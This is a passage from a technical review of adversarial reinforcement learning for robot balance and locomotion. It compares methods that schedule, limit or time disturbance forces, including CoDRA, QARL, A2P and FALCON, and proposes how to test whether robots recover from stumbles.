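Lee and Lee trained CoDRA with 20 seeds on two tasks in which a cart balances a pole. In one of them, the double pendulum, a second pole is hinged to the top of the first, and a fall ends the episode. At a test force of 4, CoDRA's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. CoDRA fell in 8 percent of episodes, while the baselines fell in 54 to 100 percent. The share of falls is the clearer measure, because cost stops building up after a fall.

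On the single pendulum, CoDRA did not beat RARL. In two comparisons where RARL was the best rival, CoDRA's average costs were 1.91 and 34.14, and RARL's were 0.59 and 28.48. The standard deviations are so large that neither difference is distinguishable from chance (t = 1.5 and 0.9).

CoDRA was weaker when masses changed. At one corner of the grid of changed masses, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for another method. On the single pendulum, with a pole a quarter as heavy and a cart twice as heavy as in training, its cost was 16.67, against 10.44 for ordinary DDPG. Averaged over all the masses tested on that pendulum, CoDRA's cost was 6.77, against 3.17 for DDPG with *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator at random during training. That difference falls just short of significance (t = 2.0).

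Lee and Lee also replaced the learned adversary with random forces. This ablation matters because the ratio can drive the adversary's chosen forces towards zero. CoDRA adds exploration noise to those forces, so the protagonist would then still be training against random ones. Averaged over the changed masses, CoDRA's advantage over random forces was not distinguishable from chance (t = −1.3). Any robustness to mass that CoDRA has may therefore come from training against forces of any kind rather than well-aimed ones. A plot of the adversary's average force during training would help to settle this.

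The large benefit on the double pendulum fits the explanation that overly strong adversaries cause failures that teach the agent little. Heavily penalizing the adversary's use of force while the agent is a beginner would delay the falls that end episodes in this task, leaving more states in which the agent's choice of action matters. On the single pendulum, the agent keeps gathering experience after a fall, and it can recover if the cart can swing the pole back up.

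But the double pendulum is also much harder to balance than the single pendulum, in addition to ending its episodes differently, so a strong adversary could equally well make the updates unstable there. Zhai and colleagues found that RARL collapsed on the single pendulum too when the cap on force was high enough, so the adversary in Lee and Lee's single-pendulum task may have been too weak to do harm.

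An earlier version of Lee and Lee's paper, which called the method MMDDPG, compared it with RARL on two robot arms, using ten seeds. These arms can't fall over. When the arm only had to reach a target, RARL did about as well as the new method. When the arm had to push an object to a target, RARL's costs were higher and varied much more between seeds. An object knocked out of the arm's reach might be that task's equivalent of a fall, but Lee and Lee don't report how often this happened. One way to separate these explanations would be to train on the double pendulum with and without ending the episode at a fall, while recording how much the values of different actions vary.

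## Raising the adversary's strength over the course of training

CoDRA penalizes the adversary less for using force as the protagonist improves, so the adversary can push harder later in training. Other methods raise the adversary's strength directly, either on a schedule or according to how well the protagonist is doing.

### Waiting until the agent has basic skills

The simplest schedule keeps the adversary out of the first part of training. In one experiment, a car earned no reward when the adversary took part from the start. Pan and colleagues let the car practise alone for 550,000 steps. They chose this number because the car's share of random actions fell from 100 percent to 2 percent over the first 500,000 steps, and they allowed another 50,000 for learning to settle.

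The adversary is untrained when it joins, so its first attacks are ineffective and improve as it learns. This makes the change from no attacks to full attacks more gradual. Pan and colleagues report no results for other starting times, so the delay before the adversary joins may be longer than the car needed.

*ADAPT* (2026) describes a similar schedule for a humanoid robot, which first learns to walk undisturbed and then to follow speed commands under growing external forces. In both stages, the policy receives an estimate of the disturbance as an input. Training programs usually rescale each input by its typical size so far. If the estimates vary by about 1 newton in the first stage, a 50-newton push in the second enters the network as 50, while most other inputs lie between −3 and 3. *ADAPT* therefore normalises the disturbance inputs separately, in a way that suits both stages.

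An agent trained without disturbances may also learn a gait that any push upsets, like the weaker controller in Zhang, Hu and Başar's linear example. More training of the same kind may not fix this.

### A fixed ramp

Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), which Sheng, Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2022, gradually raises the cap on the adversary's strength. Reddi and colleagues reimplemented it with 200 rounds of training. In their version, the cap stays at zero until round 40, then rises linearly to its full value at round 160. They based these numbers partly on earlier experiments with hand-made schedules.

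The CAT adversary has no policy network. At each time step, it runs up to 25 steps of gradient descent to find a harmful change to the protagonist's action. The cap on this change is the same in every state.

The ramp also doesn't adjust to the protagonist's progress. A walker that can run by round 30 has to wait for its first challenge, and one that still can't stand by round 100 faces half-strength attacks.

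An older method for supervised learning, also called *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), adapts the attack strength to the model's progress. It measures the share of validation examples that the model classifies correctly under every attack up to the current strength. When this share hasn't improved for ten epochs, training returns to the best parameters so far and raises the strength by one level.

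That rule is harder to use in reinforcement learning because the damage from one perturbation depends on everything that happens afterwards, whereas a classifier's answer to one image can be judged by itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) gives this as a reason why earlier adversarial curricula do not carry over to reinforcement learning.

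### From random pushes to aimed ones

Reddi and colleagues' own method, QARL, leaves the force alone and changes how well the adversary aims. It adds an entropy bonus for each player to the zero-sum game:

max_π min_ν J(π, ν) + βH(π) − αH(ν)

H is the entropy of a policy, and α and β are temperatures. (This α is unrelated to the ones in earlier sections.) The adversary minimises the whole expression, so the last term rewards it for acting randomly. Its best policy is

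ν(a|s) ∝ e^(−Q(s,a)/α)

where Q(s,a) is the protagonist's return, including the entropy terms, after the adversary pushes with a in state s. At a very high temperature all pushes are equally likely. As α approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful push, and the game becomes ordinary RARL. Between these extremes, the solution is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from game theory for players who usually, but not always, choose their better options.

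The formula is the same as for the entropic adversary, which is penalized for KL divergence. A policy's entropy equals a constant minus its KL divergence from uniformly random pushing, so QARL's adversary in effect starts from random pushes and incurs a penalty of α for each unit of divergence from them.

The same temperature therefore produces different behaviour in different states. The table gives the probability that an adversary choosing between two pushes picks the more harmful one. The returns are invented, but they fit tasks where the reward is at most 1 per step and the discounted return cannot exceed about 99.

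| Posture | Return after each push | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both feet planted | 70.00 or 69.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Mid-stride | 70 or 69 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On the floor | 3 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a temperature of α = 0.05, the adversary pushes almost at random while both feet are planted, but it almost always chooses the harmful push in mid-stride. The attack's strength therefore varies by state, but as the temperature falls, the states where a push does the most damage are the first to lose the protection of random pushes.

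The two right-hand columns are close to the temperatures that Reddi and colleagues used, which start at a mean of 0.05 and have a target of 0.001. By this formula, even the starting adversary is random only where the choice of push makes very little difference to the return. But its critic has not yet learned these differences, so its first pushes are more random than the table suggests.

A random adversary also pushes fairly hard. If it draws each push uniformly between −1 and 1, the average push has half the maximum force. These pushes do less harm mainly because they tend to cancel out. Over 25 steps, full pushes in one direction add up to 25, while independent random pushes typically add up to about 3 in either direction.

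### When to lower the temperature

QARL keeps a probability distribution p over temperatures and draws several values from it in each round. Both players receive the current temperature as an input, so the protagonist can adapt its gait to how well its opponent aims. After enough test episodes, the program moves p towards a target distribution concentrated near zero. It minimises KL(p‖p_target) under two conditions:

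- the protagonist's expected return, averaged over p, stays at or above a threshold ξ
- KL(p‖p_old) stays at or below 0.5, where p_old is the distribution before the update

The second condition limits how suddenly the adversary can change. With Reddi and colleagues' settings, the mean temperature can fall from 0.050 to about 0.043 in the first update, and the full descent takes at least a dozen updates. When they tried a much smaller limit, the adversary was still not fully rational by the end of training. With a much larger limit, the adversary's behaviour changed faster than the protagonist could adapt, and the protagonist's poor returns then stopped the curriculum from advancing.

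The return threshold makes the schedule depend on progress. On a hopping task, the temperature fell while the return was above the threshold and rose or stayed the same while it was below. But the thresholds are low, at 5 for the hopper and 10 for the walker. By the reward formula for Walker-Run, a walker that only stands still would have a discounted return of about 17, so the adversary can become fully rational before the walker has taken a step. The threshold protects against collapse but doesn't ensure that the protagonist has learned the task.

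### QARL's results

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. To separate the effect of the adversary's aim from that of its force, they added a baseline called Force Curriculum, which uses the same automatic schedule to control the cap on force, starting near zero. The table shows the change relative to soft actor-critic trained without an adversary. Robustness is the return when masses, frictions and similar properties are changed.

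| Method | What changes over training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | force, on a fixed ramp | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | force, automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | aim, automatically | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Reddi and colleagues don't define the performance column precisely, but they describe the baselines' losses as losses in nominal performance. QARL is the only method that gains in both columns. Surprisingly, the two methods that gradually raise the force lost more performance than RARL, which has no schedule, so starting with weak attacks was evidently not enough to prevent the protagonist's losses.

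Force Curriculum is a better comparison for QARL than CAT is, because CAT's adversary changes the protagonist's actions instead of applying forces to the body. Force Curriculum's adversary is weak early in training but always aims for the worst push, whereas QARL's protagonist faces large and varied forces from the start. That variety might explain much of QARL's robustness to changed masses. Lee and Lee's ablation of CoDRA is consistent with this explanation, since random forces gave about as much robustness to mass as learned ones. An adversary that stays random throughout training would test the explanation, but the comparison has no such baseline.

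The gain may also vary widely between tasks around its average of 48.7 percent. If that average is a mean of percentages, a single task on which the baseline score rises from 5 to 20 contributes 20 of the 48.7 points. When Wu and colleagues later compared the two methods on four tasks, QARL scored higher than RARL against fresh adversaries on two and lower on the other two.

Two individual tasks give better evidence of lost learning. In one, a cart must swing a pole upright and gets a reward only when the pole is up. RARL and MixedNE-LD did especially badly on this task because an adversary that keeps the pole down makes all returns zero.

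The other is the maze with the four-legged robot, where the adversary blows a sideways wind in one zone. RARL settled on a poor policy. QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move forward with the others, and it still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training. Force Curriculum was the only other method that sometimes reached the goal in that wind. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to robots that must avoid moving obstacles.

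### A2P

Liu and colleagues found that a fixed attack strength forces a choice between ordinary performance and robustness. Their method, A2P, adjusts the strength during training. It uses Tessler and colleagues' blended actions, with the adversary's share, ε, starting at 0.1. At each step, the program measures the distance d between the protagonist's action and the adversary's, compares it with a running average D of earlier distances, and updates both:

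ε ← ε + c · sgn(D − d) · σ(|D − d|)

D ← βD + (1 − β)d

Here c is a learning rate, β is 0.5, and σ is presumably the logistic function. If so, σ is at least 0.5, so even a tiny difference between D and d moves ε by half of c or more.

A2P keeps one running value of the attack strength, ε. When it trains on a batch from the replay buffer, it uses the current ε for every step in the batch, whether the robot was standing firmly or about to fall. The strength therefore depends on recent history and hardly at all on the state, although Liu and colleagues write that A2P selects a suitable perturbation "for each sample".

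The formula also contradicts its accompanying explanation. Liu and colleagues say they weaken the attack when the adversary's action is close to the protagonist's. But if the running average D is 1.0 and the new distance d is 0.6, the actions are closer than usual, so D − d is positive and the printed formula raises ε.

One argument for the printed version is that it keeps the size of the actual disturbance steadier. The blended action differs from the protagonist's by ε times the distance d, and the printed version raises ε when d shrinks.

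The program probably follows the printed formula rather than the reverse rule, because the hopper scored 2,972 with β = 1, one of several values tested. With β = 1, the running average stays at its starting value of 0, so every distance is above it. The printed formula then lowers ε until the adversary has no influence. The reverse rule would raise ε until the protagonist has no control over its legs, which would make such a score unlikely.

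But then the hopper trained with almost no adversary in that run, and it did about as well as with the best setting, β = 0.5, which scored 3,043. The two settings also did about equally well under attacks on the hopper's observations, scoring 2,566 and 2,621 with standard deviations of about 800. The only alternative is that the learning rate was so small that ε hardly moved, in which case A2P amounts to a fixed strength of 0.1. Liu and colleagues report neither the value of c nor a plot of ε over training.

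Their main comparison is more favourable. They trained a hopper, a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid with five seeds each and tested them on 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P did better than both soft actor-critic and a fixed attack strength on all four robots, most clearly on the hopper and the walker. Its returns during training stayed close to those of soft actor-critic, while the fixed attack lowered them. A2P also did better than a version that picked the attack strength ε at random. These results could mean that A2P chose ε well or that it kept ε small.

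### Fragile states late in training

A schedule protects the agent early in training, but the adversary eventually reaches full strength and can then attack fragile states as hard as any others. The standing robot in the pendulum model can survive a push of 0.31 m/s when upright, but only a fifth of that when leaning forward by 8 cm. If the cap on the push follows the CAT ramp over 200 rounds and ends at 0.31 m/s, it passes a fifth of that value in round 64. For the remaining 136 rounds, the adversary can topple the leaning robot whatever the robot does. Yet the cap doesn't reach half the upright robot's limit until round 100.

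A strong attack late in training does less harm than the same attack would at the start, because the protagonist already knows how to do the task. It may also have learned to avoid postures in which it is easily knocked over, though a walker cannot avoid them altogether.

A schedule that raises the adversary's strength only as the protagonist improves is limited by the most fragile state the protagonist cannot avoid. On a route with a narrow bridge, for example, returns collapse as soon as the attack is too strong for the bridge, and the schedule then stops raising the strength in every other state too.

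### Force curricula for humanoid robots

Engineers who train humanoid robots to carry and pull loads use similar schedules, usually with random forces in place of a learned adversary. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in thousands of parallel simulated environments, with forces of up to 40 newtons sideways and 50 newtons downwards on each wrist. Each environment has its own force factor between 0 and 1, which starts at 0. The factor rises by 0.02 if an episode lasts more than 200 steps (four seconds) and drops by 0.02 if the robot fails sooner.

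Because the steps up and down are equal, the factor settles where the robot survives four seconds in about half of its episodes, unless the factor reaches 1 first. Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score, p(1 − p), is highest at this success rate. A simple counter is therefore enough to find this level, which a zero-sum adversary would exceed.

Dang and colleagues never apply wrist forces in a fifth of the environments, so that the robot doesn't forget how to move without a load or come to rely on the forces for balance. An ordinary adversarial schedule has no attack-free environments once the adversary reaches full strength.

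When the robot is trained to carry objects against its body, each combination of object and grasp has its own weight limit. The limit starts at 0.5 kg, rises by 10 percent after a full 20-second episode, and shrinks by the same factor after a failure. Reaching the maximum of 5 kg takes 25 more successes than failures. An awkward grasp therefore keeps a lower limit than an easy one. But the weight doesn't change within an episode, so the robot carries the same load at the most fragile moment of its stride as at the safest.

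*Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) also uses a force curriculum. Its G1 robot can carry 4 kg and push or pull a cart loaded with 112.8 kg.

*FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines a schedule with a limit that depends on the robot's posture. A global factor scales the forces on the hands and rises during training. Before applying a force, the program also computes how much the arm can bear in its current position. For each direction, it divides each joint's spare torque by the torque that one newton at the hand would cause at that joint, and takes the smallest result as the limit.

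Suppose a shoulder can produce 25 newton-metres. With the arm stretched out and the hand 0.4 m away, holding the arm up takes 5 newton-metres, leaving 20, so the hand can bear 20/0.4 = 50 newtons. With the arm folded and the hand 0.2 m away, holding it up takes 2.5, leaving 22.5, so the hand can bear about 112 newtons. If no other joint is weaker, the forces applied to the folded arm are more than twice as large.

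Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without this limit, which drew forces of up to 100 newtons in most directions whatever the arm's position. Its schedule stalled at 60 percent of full strength because the forces kept exceeding what the joints could bear. In tests with the largest forces the arms could withstand, the version without the limit had an error of 0.61 in following arm commands, compared with 0.36 for the version with it, and an error of 0.54 in walking speed, compared with 0.39. It also performed worse when no force was applied.

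This is an example of the bridge problem, because the weak postures held back the schedule for the strong ones. The limit also made the choice of overall cap less important. When Zhang and colleagues roughly halved the range of allowed forces but kept the limit, the arm error under large forces changed only from 0.36 to 0.37.

The version without the limit trained under stronger forces on average, so some of the difference may come from the overall strength of the forces rather than how they varied with posture. The test forces also stayed within the limit, which only one version had trained with. A fairer control would apply the limited forces at random, regardless of posture.

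Zhang and colleagues limit the force to what the arm can withstand, but a force within that limit can still pull the robot over in mid-stride. A limit that accounts for balance could use the *capture point*, which Dang and colleagues compute. This is the point where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. In the pendulum model, the capture point lies at x + v/ω, and a standing robot falls once this point passes its toes. Dang and colleagues use it to correct the robot's movements during training and to penalise the robot for needing corrections. With this addition, the robot survived torso pushes of up to 130 newtons from every direction, compared with 110 newtons without it and 80 for FALCON.

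They don't use the capture point to limit the forces. A limit that kept it between the heels and toes would allow pushing the upright robot five times as hard as the leaning one. This would be too strict for walking, because the capture point moves outside the supporting foot at every stride and the robot recovers with its next step. The limit would have to account for where the next foot will land, as Dang and colleagues' calculation already does.

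## What the agent loses when the adversary holds back

Any limit on the adversary prevents some useful falls along with the useless ones. The agent can't easily make up for the useful ones by exploring, because a walker that already walks well stays close to its usual gait, and random pushes seldom move it far from that gait.

### Falls that random pushes never cause

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed the body of a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis as it walked on flat ground. They tried four kinds of random push, including pushes at maximum force in random directions. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, so the true fall rate is very likely below 0.3 percent. A learned adversary with the same force limit toppled the robot every time. It received the robot's state and chose a new force at every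 control step, so it could time its pushes to the stride. Three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics managed to topple the robot by joystick in the five minutes they had.

A second experiment suggests that many such falls are preventable, which matters because falls that nothing could have prevented would be useless for training. Shi and colleagues attacked a stronger controller, used in a DARPA competition for underground robots. Their adversary altered the controller's speed commands and tilt reading and pushed the robot's feet. They then trained the controller further, with a 5 percent chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. Before this training, tilt errors of 3 degrees were enough to topple the robot. Afterward, new adversaries could not topple it even with errors of up to 5 degrees. The controller's average error in following speed commands changed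 by at most 0.008 m/s.

The adversary in this experiment rarely attacked, but did so at full strength. Shi and colleagues warn that the controller may become overcautious if too many of the simulated robots are attacked. For a controller that can already walk, limiting how often a strong adversary attacks may therefore work as well as limiting its strength.

### Pushing a robot that is already stumbling

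The main objection to easing off near failure is that real disturbances can also come when the agent is already close to failing. A robot that trips on a kerb may hit a railing while regaining its balance, or the load it carries may shift. RACER's adversary loses reward whenever the walker's torso sinks or tilts, so the walker may get little practice in those postures and even less at being pushed in them. If one training step in 2,000 comes from a deep stumble, only about one in eight batches of 256 steps contains such a step. Wu and colleagues report returns, but not how often the walker falls or recovers, so their results don't show whether this lack of practice does harm.

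Research on fall recovery suggests that it could. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for a 64.5 kg humanoid that has to follow speed commands, get up after a fall and carry on. Half of the training episodes start during a get-up movement, anywhere from lying down to nearly upright. Every 15 to 20 seconds, a disturbance suddenly changes the robot's speed by up to 5 m/s. Some policies also earn a reward for moving like recorded examples.

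| Training | Error in walking speed (m/s) | Gets up from the floor | Falls after a push, gets up and walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 0.07 | 0% | 8% |
| Plus examples of walking and getting up, mixed | 0.86 | 95% | 92% |
| Plus examples matched to the robot's posture | 0.13 | 97% | 97% |

The policy that never got up from the floor followed speed commands most accurately, so a test of walking alone would have ranked it first. The first row also shows that practice in dangerous states isn't always enough. That policy trained without the examples, and the reward for raising its torso didn't teach it to stand. This fits the earlier account of fallen robots, which learn nothing until some movements score better than others.

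Fu and colleagues also help the robot during training by applying an upward force to its head whenever it isn't upright. The force starts at 400 newtons and shrinks once the robot gets up in more than 80 percent of attempts. With this help, the robot no longer needed any support after about 1,900 iterations, whereas a robot trained without it took about 16,900 iterations to get up in 80 percent of attempts. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is large. A robot that can't yet get up may therefore need a force that helps it rather than one that opposes it.

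None of this tests the objection directly. The disturbances come at least 15 seconds apart and the robot takes about two seconds to get up, so a push rarely hits it while it is recovering from the previous one.

Other fall-recovery methods also create dangerous states deliberately. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trains one policy in cycles of making the robot fall and having it stand up. Similarly, if an adversary avoids dangerous states, a designer can start some episodes with the agent already stumbling. The agent then practices recovering, but still not while being pushed.

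### Sparing only what no action can survive

Training needs to leave out only the pushes that no policy could recover from. A push that a stumbling robot could survive should stay, however close the robot is to falling. The target strength in each state is therefore just below that of the largest push the best possible policy could survive. That limit is much lower for a leaning robot than for an upright one.

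The largest survivable push also depends on the pushes that follow. A walker may survive 100 newtons now but not another 100 at the next step, so the limit has to account for future pushes, as Schott and colleagues' floor does.

The most useful pushes for a beginning agent may be far weaker than the survivable limit, because it learns most when it survives about half of them. *LiRA* (2024) describes how ordinary disturbances affected a real four-legged robot too little for it to learn any response, while those near the maximum easily toppled it and risked damage. The method therefore aims for an intermediate strength.

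A simulator can help find the limit by saving a state and replaying the same stumble and push while the agent tries different responses. As in So and colleagues' method, one recovery shows that the push is survivable, but repeated failures don't show that recovery is impossible.

The reply also leaves out the damage a fall can do. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a robot to soften the impact of a fall and then stand up, as one continuous process that starts with the push. If the reward penalizes damage, actions still differ in value when a fall is certain, since a robot that bends its knees may land more softly than one that locks them. An agent that never meets a push it can't withstand won't learn to fall well. Training should therefore exclude only the unrecoverable states that are uninformative.

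### Attacking the moments that matter most

Several methods concentrate their effort where a mistake costs most, which is often close to failure. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for attacks on trained agents that play Atari games. In Pong, a false image hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is near its paddle. Their adversary attacks only when the agent strongly prefers one action. It measures the preference as

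c(s) = (probability of the most preferred action) − (probability of the least preferred action)

For agents that learn action values instead of probabilities, the timed attack first converts each value Q into a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a temperature. Across five games, timed attacks lowered scores as much as attacking at every step but needed only a quarter as many attacks.

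Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, use a similar quantity for defence. Their *state importance weight* is

w(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The next table compares both quantities with a hand-written risk function like RACER's, for a walker with two possible actions. The action values are invented, T is 50, and height and uprightness each have a weight of 1 in the risk function.

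| Walker | Values of the two actions | w(s) | c(s) | R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both feet planted | 300 and 295 | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tipping | 230 and 90 | 140 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| On the floor | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

R(s) is highest when the walker is on the floor, where its choice of action no longer matters. The other two measures peak while the walker is tipping and drop to zero once it has fallen. Unlike a penalty on danger, they distinguish dangerous states where the agent can still learn from those where it can't.

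These measures have weaknesses as guides for an adversary, though. A robot with continuous controls can make itself fall from almost any standing posture, so w(s) may be high nearly everywhere. It would be more useful to compare only the actions that an attack can bring about. The measures also indicate where to attack but not how hard, and a strong enough push makes the tipping walker's two actions equally bad.

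An adversary can also learn when to attack. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains an adversary that chooses at every step whether to attack a Unitree G1 humanoid. It can distort the robot's sensor readings, motor commands and joint torques. Its reward rises when the robot tilts, shakes or falls, and drops by a fixed amount λ for each attack. In one example, it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked just as the robot was about to climb stairs.

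The table gives the share of trials in which the robot completed its task:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Timed attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Random and learned disturbances had the same limits, so the two zeros show how much a test with random disturbances can miss. The 95.7 percent is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether that adversary was new to the agent. On a real robot, the agent from the last row crossed difficult ground in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the agent trained with random disturbances.

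As attacks grew stronger, agents trained under constant attack lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than agents trained under timed attacks, and they ended up below agents trained with random disturbances. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 made attacks rarer and improved the agent, but raising it to 10 made attacks so rare that the agent got worse. Timed attacks are also less frequent than constant ones, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of attacking less often. A comparison with an adversary that attacks equally often but at random moments would separate them.

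This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' result, in which stronger attacks in risky states made training unstable, but the setups differ. The G1 could already walk when the attacks began, and its adversary stayed within the limits used for random disturbances. If the 95.7 percent figure holds up, the robot could also learn to survive nearly all of the attacks. Wu and colleagues' walker learned from scratch against an adversary with a much cruder limit. Strong attacks in fragile states may well help a skilled agent that can survive them and harm a beginner that can't.

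Another approach leaves the adversary out of the simulator. Liang and colleagues train a second critic to estimate the return under the worst attack. Its target is

y = r + γ min Q_worst(s′,a′)

where the minimum covers every action that a false observation could trick the policy into taking. If a false reading could make the tipping walker lock its knee, the critic uses the value of locking the knee, but the walker doesn't have to fall to find this out. The policy then learns to raise both its ordinary value and this worst-case value. It also learns to act alike on similar observations, and w(s) makes this matter more in important states.

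On the simulated walker, this method earned 20 percent more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which trained a real adversary. It also needed about half as many training samples. Removing w(s) made a simulated cheetah less robust, especially against learned attacks. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to attacks on the agent's actions.

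An agent can therefore become robust without an adversary that forces it into bad states, at least when attacks work through the agent's own actions. A critic can estimate what follows a locked knee because the agent has sometimes locked its knee, but it has no such data about a shove to the torso. Its estimates are also likely to be poor for postures the agent has never been in, so something still has to put the agent in those postures.

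An attack also needs to be restrained when it is built into a calculation. Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization*, show this in a grid world with a goal worth 0 and a trap worth −10. Their worst-case calculation always replaces the next square with its least valuable neighbour. The goal's value then never spreads to the squares around it, and after 12 iterations the agent heads for the trap. They fix this by mixing the value of the normal next state with that of the worst one. With equal weights, a next square worth 0 beside one worth −10 counts as −5 instead of −10, so the agent can again tell a good move from a bad one.

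### Variety instead of force

A single strong adversary can also leave the agent unprepared for other attacks because it attacks in only one way. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given place always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there. It then stumbles when the wind stops, and does even worse when the wind blows from the south.

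Shi and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They trained their robot to resist an adversary that could push it to one side but not the other. A new adversary that could push both ways then toppled the robot, mostly with pushes in the direction missing from its training.

Vinitsky and colleagues instead train several adversaries, each starting from different random parameters, and pick one at random for each episode. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by attacking differently. In their tests on a hopper, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, agents trained against several adversaries resisted new adversaries that could exploit agents trained against only one.

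Using a population of adversaries adds variety but doesn't protect the agent in fragile states, since each adversary is still rewarded for knocking it over. It does weaken the adversaries somewhat, because each one learns only from its own episodes. With ten adversaries, each gets a tenth of the experience.

A *time-constrained* adversary can change its disturbance only gradually. Shi and colleagues limited the change to 10 percent of the maximum every 0.02 seconds, so reversing a full push takes 0.4 seconds. Without smoothing, learned attacks tended to jump between the extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do. The agent also has time to notice a gradual push and respond, and a force that unbalances a walker in one half of its stride may steady it in the other. But the adversary can still build up force before a moment when the agent is vulnerable, and the agent gets no practice with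 sudden pushes.

Training against too narrow a set of disturbances can leave an agent worse off than ordinary training would. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by two methods to withstand tiny worst-case changes in the image. When the image was slightly brighter, a robustly trained agent lost almost its entire score, while an ordinary one was hardly affected. Korkmaz found similar differences for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

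The results are mixed. In the game BankHeist, blurring the image lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98 percent and one robust agent's by only 0.3 percent, but several of the other changes ruined every agent's performance. The robust training methods made the agents' responses to small image changes more stable without using an adversary that drives the agent into failure. The study is therefore evidence against narrow training, but it provides little evidence about adversaries that are too strong.

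### A fair test of restraint

Many studies test robustness by changing the robot's mass and the floor's friction. Each change usually lasts the whole episode, and the robot usually starts in an ordinary posture. These tests show whether its gait still works under slightly different physical conditions. A robot with a steady gait can score well without ever recovering from a stumble, so the tests could fail to reveal that a robot trained against a restrained adversary hasn't learned to recover.

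A new adversary at full strength would find rare, well-timed sequences of pushes that no fixed mass or friction produces. It should start from random parameters and face no penalty for dangerous states, even if the training adversary was penalized for them. Shi and colleagues found that each run of their method settled on one way of attacking, so the test should use several adversaries and report the most harmful. Some should be rewarded for making the robot fall, because when Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but didn't topple it. The tester can then lower the force limit until the robot stays up to find the smallest force that can topple it, which is more informative than a single score at one strength.

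Starting episodes with the robot off balance measures its ability to recover separately from its ability to avoid stumbling. Every agent should face the same set of starting states, with different leans, speeds and positions in the stride. A specialist policy trained only on recovery can help show which of these states are survivable. Some trials should add another push while the robot is recovering, because the objection is about that situation.

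Mean return can hide falls. A walker that earns 300 in every episode has the same mean as one that earns 500 in six episodes out of ten and falls at once in the other four. The test should therefore report how often the robot falls, how often it recovers and how long recovery takes. *ADP* (2026) defines a humanoid's fall as its torso touching the ground, its body dropping below 0.30 m or a tilt of more than about 53 degrees. Recovery time runs until the errors in speed and posture are back below fixed limits. If the robot can get up, a fall shouldn't end the trial. Fu and colleagues count a recovery after a push only if the robot also returns to its commanded speed.

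The test also needs controls trained without a learned adversary, including one with no disturbances and one with random forces of the same sizes as the adversary's. If the random-force agent does equally well, aiming the forces added nothing, as seemed to be the case for mass changes in Lee and Lee's experiment. A mass sweep alone can't show whether robustness came from the aim or just from being pushed. All the controls should face the fresh adversaries too. Researchers should also choose their settings on tasks that aren't in the final test, as Vinitsky and colleagues did by keeping eight tasks for the end.

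With five training seeds per method, there is an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between methods of about two standard deviations across seeds. Detecting one standard deviation takes about 17 seeds per method. Extra test episodes don't replace seeds. Fu and colleagues tested each policy in 1,250 get-up trials, but each policy came from a single training run. The gap between 0 and 97 percent is probably too large to be luck, but a gap of a few points might be luck.

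The most telling comparison would use three adversaries: one without restraint, one that is penalized for dangerous states, as RACER's is, and one that withholds only the pushes that the agent could not survive. If the objection is right, an agent trained against RACER's adversary should do about as well as one trained against the third when masses and frictions change. But it should fall more often when it starts off balance, and the difference should be largest when another push arrives before it has recovered.
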